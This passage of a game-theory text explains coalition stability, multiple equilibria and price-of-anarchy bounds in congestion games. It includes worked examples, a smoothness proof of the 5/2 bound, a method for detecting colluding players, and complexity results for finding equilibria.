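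Some other equal-split games have no stable assignment of players to links. Suppose four players have two links worth 1 and two worth 0.1, and three of them form a coalition. If the fourth player is on one of the good links, the coalition does best by putting two members on her link and one on the other good link. Its total is then 2/3 + 1, or about 1.67, compared with 1.6 if it puts one member on each good link and one on a poor link. But the fourth player gets only 1/3, so she moves to the other good link, where she gets 1/2. The coalition then does better by rearranging its members, after which she wants to move back.

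The trio therefore has no pessimistic value, so we cannot test whether it would leave the grand coalition. If players may randomise, one equilibrium has the fourth player choosing each of the two good links with equal probability, while the trio puts one member on each good link and one on a poor link. The trio's expected total payoff is then 1.6. Dividing the grand coalition's 2.2 equally gives any three players a total of 1.65, so a trio that expected this equilibrium would stay.

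## What does it take for a conclusion to hold in every equilibrium?

To decide whether a pair gains by merging, we compare an equilibrium before the merger with one after it. If there are several equilibria before or after, the pair may gain in some comparisons and not in others. The table shows two players' combined cost or reward in each equilibrium of three earlier games.

| Game | All players act alone | The two merge |
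|---|---|---|
| Three players and six resources (cost) | 4 or 10 | 4 |
| Three drivers, road A and the highway (minutes) | 40 or 45 | 45 |
| Three links (reward) | 14, 16 or 18 | 14, 16 or 18 |

In the first game, merging never hurts the pair, but it helps only if the players started in the worse equilibrium. In the second, merging never helps, and the pair loses 5 minutes if the third driver was on the highway. In the third, the pair's reward may rise or fall by up to 4, or stay the same.

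### "Some" and "every"

In every equilibrium of the highway game, some driver takes the highway, but no particular driver takes it in every equilibrium. The same distinction matters for coalitions. When the players in the three-link game act alone, some pair always has a total of only 14, but which pair depends on the equilibrium.

Sultana and Kavitha use both words in their definitions:

a coalition blocks = in every partition that contains it, and in every equilibrium of that partition, all its members can gain

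a partition is stable = in some equilibrium of the partition, with some division of the rewards, no new coalition blocks

A new coalition forms only if it would gain in every equilibrium it might face, but a partition needs only one equilibrium that supports it. Both conditions make it easier for a partition to count as stable.

In the three-link game with a coordination cost of 5, for example, the partition into a pair and a single player counts as stable because the pair would stay together on the two best links. If the pair is on links 2 and 3 instead, it breaks up.

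A stricter test requires a partition to be stable in every current equilibrium. Sultana and Kavitha derive their interval of stable costs for a partition in a given equilibrium, so the costs that pass the stricter test are those that lie in the intervals for all the partition's equilibria. For the partition into a pair and a single player, this lowers the highest stable cost from 6 to 2. In the five-player game where the grand coalition keeps breaking up, a pair with three single players fails the stricter test at every cost, because this partition is never stable when the pair has link 4 and a share of link 1.

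The definition of blocking also lets members choose how to divide their reward after they know which equilibrium they are in. If they can make side payments, the timing of this choice makes no difference, because they could agree in advance to divide their new total in proportion to their old rewards. That rule gives every member more whenever the new total is higher than the old one.

### Stability whatever the players expect

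Even the stricter test assumes that new coalitions are pessimistic. A partition is fully robust if, in each of its equilibria, the rewards can be divided so that no new coalition could gain, whatever partition and equilibrium follow. This means that for every possible new coalition, its members must together already receive at least the coalition's optimistic value.

In the three-link game, a player who leaves a coalition could get as much as 10. A pair has at most 18 to share and the grand coalition has 24, so neither can give every member 10. Therefore, no partition with a coalition of two or more players is fully robust, whatever the coordination cost.

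If all three players act alone, the only possible deviations are mergers. The two players on links 2 and 3 have a total of 14 and could get as much as 18 − b by merging, where b is the coordination cost. All three players have a total of 24 and would get 24 − 2b by merging. So acting alone is fully robust when b is at least 4. When b is lower, whether the players stay alone depends on what they expect.

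### Claims about equilibria that do not exist

A claim about every equilibrium is automatically true if there are none. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky's example with four drivers has no pure equilibrium once three of them merge, so the claims that the three gain in every pure equilibrium and that they lose in every one are both true.

The same problem can distort a pessimistic value. The minimum of an empty set is usually defined as infinity, so if no partition that contains a coalition has an equilibrium, the coalition's pessimistic value is infinite and it appears to block every outcome. If only some of those partitions lack an equilibrium, they drop out of the minimum unnoticed, as if the outsiders could never group themselves that way. We therefore need to check that equilibria exist before taking a minimum over them.

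Allowing players to randomise guarantees at least one equilibrium in any finite game, but it can also add bad ones. In the first two-road game, where road A takes 10 minutes per car and road B takes 15, both pure equilibria have a total of 25 minutes. In a third equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability 0.8. Each driver's expected time is 18 minutes on either road, so the expected total is 36. A conclusion that holds in every pure equilibrium may fail in this one.

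### Games with only one possible outcome

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to show that all equilibria give the coalition the same payoff. It is not enough for the equilibria to have the same loads or total cost. In the earlier game with three drivers and a total of 55 minutes, two drivers acting separately spend a combined 35 or 40 minutes, depending on which driver is on road B.

A dominant strategy, which is best whatever the others do, gives a stronger guarantee. In the game with six resources, a pair that merges does best on its short options whatever the third player does, so we can predict the pair's choice without assuming that the third player plays an equilibrium strategy.

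In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) design congestion games with this property to find out who is secretly cooperating. In their model, a platform such as a ride-hailing company proposes a game and a strategy for each player, then observes who would depart from the proposal. Members of a coalition share their rewards and act as one player.

To test whether players i and j cooperate, the platform makes i use resource 1 and lets j choose between resources 1 and 2. The cost of using resource 1 equals its load, and the cost of using resource 2 is always 2.5. The platform proposes that j use resource 1.

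| Player j's choice | Player i's cost | Player j's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If j acts for herself, she stays on resource 1. If she and i are in the same coalition, she moves to resource 2, which raises her own cost by 0.5 but lowers i's by 1. Only j has a choice, so each case has only one equilibrium, and we can tell from her choice whether the two cooperate.

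The platform can run many of these tests at once by adding up their costs. Suppose players 1 and 4 secretly form one pair and players 2 and 3 form another. In the first round, the platform tests each player against everyone with a lower number. Players 3 and 4 depart from the proposal, so each has a partner with a lower number. In the second round, the platform tests both against player 1 only. Player 4 departs and player 3 does not, so player 4's partner is player 1 and player 3's partner is player 2.

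With n players, the platform keeps halving each player's list of possible partners and needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, so 11 rounds are enough for 1,000 players. No method can do much better, because each round gives at most n yes-or-no answers and there are very many possible partitions.

The three-link game has the same six equilibria whether the players act alone, as a pair against one, or all together, so an observer cannot tell who is cooperating from the links they use.

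Xu and colleagues assume that the platform observes every player without error and that players do not try to mislead it. They leave noisy observations and strategic players to future work. Their approach also requires designing the game, which a coalition on an existing road network cannot do.

### Why no equilibrium costs more than 5/2 of the minimum

Even when a game has several equilibria, it may be possible to bound them all at once. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument, which Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) restate in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, does this without finding any of them.

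Let s be any equilibrium and s* the profile with the lowest total cost. Suppose each player considers switching to her strategy in s* while everyone else stays in s. Since s is an equilibrium, none of them would gain. Adding up their costs gives

total cost of s ≤ sum over players of (the player's cost if she alone switches to her strategy in s*)

A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two profiles s and s*, the sum on the right is at most λ × (total cost of s*) + μ × (total cost of s). If μ is less than 1, we can combine the two inequalities and rearrange:

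total cost of s ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × (total cost of s*)

It remains to find λ and μ for affine costs. Take a resource whose cost to each user is a × load + b, with a and b nonnegative. Let x be its load in s and y its load in s*. Each of the y players who use it in s* would find at most x + 1 users there after switching alone. The resource therefore adds at most y × [a(x + 1) + b] to the sum. For all whole numbers x and y that are not negative,

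y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²

- If y = 0, the left side is zero.
- If y = 1, the inequality is equivalent to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which is true because no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 2.
- If y is at least 2, multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side leaves (x − 3y/2)² + (11/4)y² − 3y, which is positive.

We multiply the inequality by a. The constant b adds b·y to the left side, and b·y is at most (5/3)b·y + (1/3)b·x. Summing over all resources shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is therefore (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

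The step with b fails if b can be negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that the price of anarchy is then unbounded, even with two players, two strategies and four resources whose costs are positive and nondecreasing over the loads that can arise.

### How fragile are the worst equilibria?

In the costly equilibrium of the game with totals of 6 and 15, every inequality in the proof holds with equality. Each h resource has one user in both profiles, and each g resource has two users in the costly equilibrium and one in the best profile. These are exactly the cases where (x − 1)(x − 2) = 0.

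The first step is an equality as well, so no player would lose by switching alone to her strategy in the best profile. Hill and colleagues prove this for any game that reaches the highest ratio for its class. They conclude that such equilibria are probably rare, because the costs must be finely tuned, and that players could avoid them by randomising between equally good strategies.

This is less reassuring for equilibria slightly below the bound. In the earlier version with a fixed cost of 0.1 on each short option, the costly equilibrium is strict, and its total cost is about 2.38 times the minimum (15/6.3).

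Hill and colleagues measure the players' preference for staying by the stability margin, S. To calculate it, they add up the extra cost each player would incur by switching alone to their strategy in the best profile, then divide by the equilibrium's total cost. In the modified game, S is 0.3/15 = 0.02. Including this extra cost in the smoothness argument lowers the bound to λ/(1 − μ + S), or about 2.43 here. The bound falls to 1 only when S reaches 1, where the separate switches would double the players' summed cost. Hill and colleagues use a linear program to find tighter bounds for some values of S.

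### A bound for every partition

Smoothness arguments also apply after coalitions form. Suppose each coalition minimises its members' total cost, and let s be an equilibrium among the coalitions. Then no coalition can lower its total cost by switching all its members to their strategies in s* while the outsiders stay in s.

If a coalition has k of the y players who use a resource in s*, it finds at most x + k users there after switching. Since k is at most y, all the coalitions together add at most y × [a(x + y) + b]. This time we can use

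y(x + y) ≤ (7/4)y² + (1/3)x²

because the right side exceeds the left by (1/3)(x − 3y/2)², which is never negative. The game among coalitions is therefore smooth with λ = 7/4 and μ = 1/3, which gives a bound of (7/4)/(2/3) = 21/8, or 2.625. With affine costs, the total cost is at most 2.625 times the minimum in every pure equilibrium of every partition. The claim is not empty, because with these costs the game among coalitions has a potential and so has a pure equilibrium.

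But this bounds only the total cost of all players, and one coalition's share can still vary widely. In the three-link game, every equilibrium has the highest possible total reward, so the price of anarchy is 1, but the pair's reward still depends on which equilibrium is played.

### Bounds for strong equilibria

If players can deviate jointly, some of the worst equilibria may become unstable, and the rest may have a better bound. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) adapts smoothness to strong equilibria.

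Let s be a strong equilibrium and s* any other strategy profile. If all players switched to s* together, at least one of them, whom we call player 1, would not gain. If everyone except player 1 switched, at least one of those who did, whom we call player 2, would not gain. Repeating this orders all the players. Each player's cost in s is at most her cost if she and everyone after her switched to s* while the players before her kept their strategies in s.

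A game is coalitionally smooth if, for every order of the players, the sum of these costs is at most λ × (total cost of s*) + μ × (total cost of s). As before, the total cost of any strong equilibrium is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum total cost.

This makes a large difference when users split the fixed cost of a link equally. Suppose y players use a link in s*. If they switch in the order above, the first shares the link with at least y − 1 others, the next with at least y − 2, and the last may pay for it alone. Together they pay at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/y times the cost of the link. So λ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of players, and μ is zero. With ten players, a strong equilibrium costs at most about 2.93 times the minimum, while an ordinary equilibrium can cost ten times the minimum.

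These bounds are no help if the game has no strong equilibrium, as in the example where two drivers choose a road in the morning and again in the afternoon. For games in which players maximise rewards, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues also study what happens when random groups form repeatedly and each group chooses the actions that maximise its members' total reward. The guarantee for the long-run average is weaker by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for n players. With ten players, a guarantee of half the best total falls to about 17 per cent of it.

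### Groups of up to k players

Large coalitions may be unable to coordinate, so it is useful to know how much small ones can achieve. In a k-strong equilibrium, no group of up to k players has reason to deviate together. The k-strong price of anarchy compares the worst of these equilibria with the best profile. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) and the later *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* study this ratio for groups that try to achieve the best total for all players, not just for their own members. Such groups cannot improve on the best profile, so in this setting a k-strong equilibrium always exists.

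Even players who want to lower the total cost can remain in a costly equilibrium if they act alone. In the game with totals of 6 and 15, the total is 15 when all three players take their long options. It rises to 16 if one player switches to her short option, but falls to 13 if two switch and to 6 if all three do. No player therefore switches alone. If pairs can act together, two players will switch, and only the best equilibrium remains. The ratio is 2.5 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

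To find the worst ratio over a class of games, both papers describe each resource by how many players use it only in the equilibrium, only in the best profile, and in both. With 20 players, these three numbers have 1,770 possible combinations. A linear program then finds the weights on these combinations that make the equilibrium as bad as possible, subject to one condition for each group size up to k.

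For congestion games with affine costs, the ratio is 3 when players act alone and minimise the total cost, which is worse than the 2.5 for selfish players. Giving individual players the best possible objective lowers the ratio only to about 2.012. Allowing larger groups improves the guarantee. The upper and lower bounds match in the four classes of games that *Bridging the Gap* covers.

Ferguson and colleagues (2023) consider games in which players try to cover valuable tasks, and a task counts once however many players cover it. Suppose player 1 can cover task A or B, player 2 can cover A or do nothing, and each task is worth 1. If player 1 covers A and player 2 does nothing, the total is 1 and neither player can raise it alone. Together they can raise it to 2 if player 1 switches to B and player 2 covers A. In general, when players can only deviate alone, an equilibrium guarantees only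 half the best total. With 20 players, the paper shows that this guarantee rises from half to all of the best total as k, the number of players who can deviate together, rises from 1 to 20.

These results do not show what a selfish coalition would gain. The groups in both papers act for the benefit of all players, and a player can belong to many groups at once. The ratios, like the 5/2 bound, measure the total over all players.

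### Giving a range instead of a number

For a single coalition, we can report the interval from its pessimistic to its optimistic value. In the three-link game, this interval is 14 to 18 for a pair. Two players gain by merging in every equilibrium if they now have less than 14 between them, and in none if they have 18 or more. Otherwise, the answer depends on the equilibrium. With a coordination cost of 3, the interval becomes 11 to 15.

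Sometimes the interval is a single point. For example, the four players who leave the grand coalition in the five-player game get 1.77 in every equilibrium, so they do not have to predict which one will occur.

Giving a separate range for each partition helps because the uncertainty may come from how outsiders group rather than from multiple equilibria. In the four-driver example, doing so replaces the range of 28 to 42 minutes for drivers 3 and 4 with a single number for each partition.

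Separate intervals can also mislead when combined, because two coalitions' worst cases may occur only in different equilibria. To answer questions about several coalitions at once, we need the equilibria themselves.

### Searching through the equilibria

Listing all the equilibria quickly becomes impractical. With ten players and severe congestion, there are 3,628,800 equilibria, one for each way to assign the players to the ten best links with one player on each link. In this case we do not need the list, because we can compute a coalition's pessimistic and optimistic values directly from the rewards of the links.

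The number of partitions also grows quickly with the number of players. If two of 20 players form a pair, the other 18 can group themselves in about 682 billion ways. When the players are interchangeable, only the sizes of the groups matter, which leaves 385 cases.

In more general games, even finding one equilibrium may be hard. Finding a pure equilibrium in road networks was already known to be hard, but players who may randomise have more equilibria, so finding one of these might have been easier. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan settled this long-standing question in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* by proving that the problem is CLS-complete. It is as hard as any problem in the class continuous local search, for which no fast general method is known.

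The proof applies even if the cost of each road is proportional to its load. It requires drivers with different starts and destinations, and an exact equilibrium rather than an approximate one. It takes the problem of finding a point where no small change to a single variable lowers a quadratic function, and constructs a road network whose equilibria give such a point.

The theorem is about finding any one equilibrium, but it also matters for finding the range of equilibrium outcomes. The worst equilibrium is itself an equilibrium, so finding it is at least as hard as finding any one equilibrium. The table compares this theorem with earlier results.

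| Task | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find one pure equilibrium | Road network, different starts and destinations | As hard as any search for a local optimum in the class PLS |
| Find one equilibrium, pure or randomised | The same, with costs proportional to load | CLS-complete |
| Find one player's best or worst pure equilibrium | One resource per player, different resources open to different players | NP-hard |
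| Find one player's worst pure equilibrium | One resource per player, the same resources open to all, costs never fall with load | Easy |
| Check whether a profile is a strong equilibrium | Road network, two drivers with the same start and destination | co-NP-hard |

The hard cases in the table describe how the work grows over a whole class of games, so they do not rule out solving a particular small game. Five players with five links have only 3,125 profiles, and a computer can check them all for every partition. Twenty players with 20 links have about 10²⁶ profiles, and computing an exact range is feasible only if the game has structure to exploit, such as interchangeable players or severe congestion.
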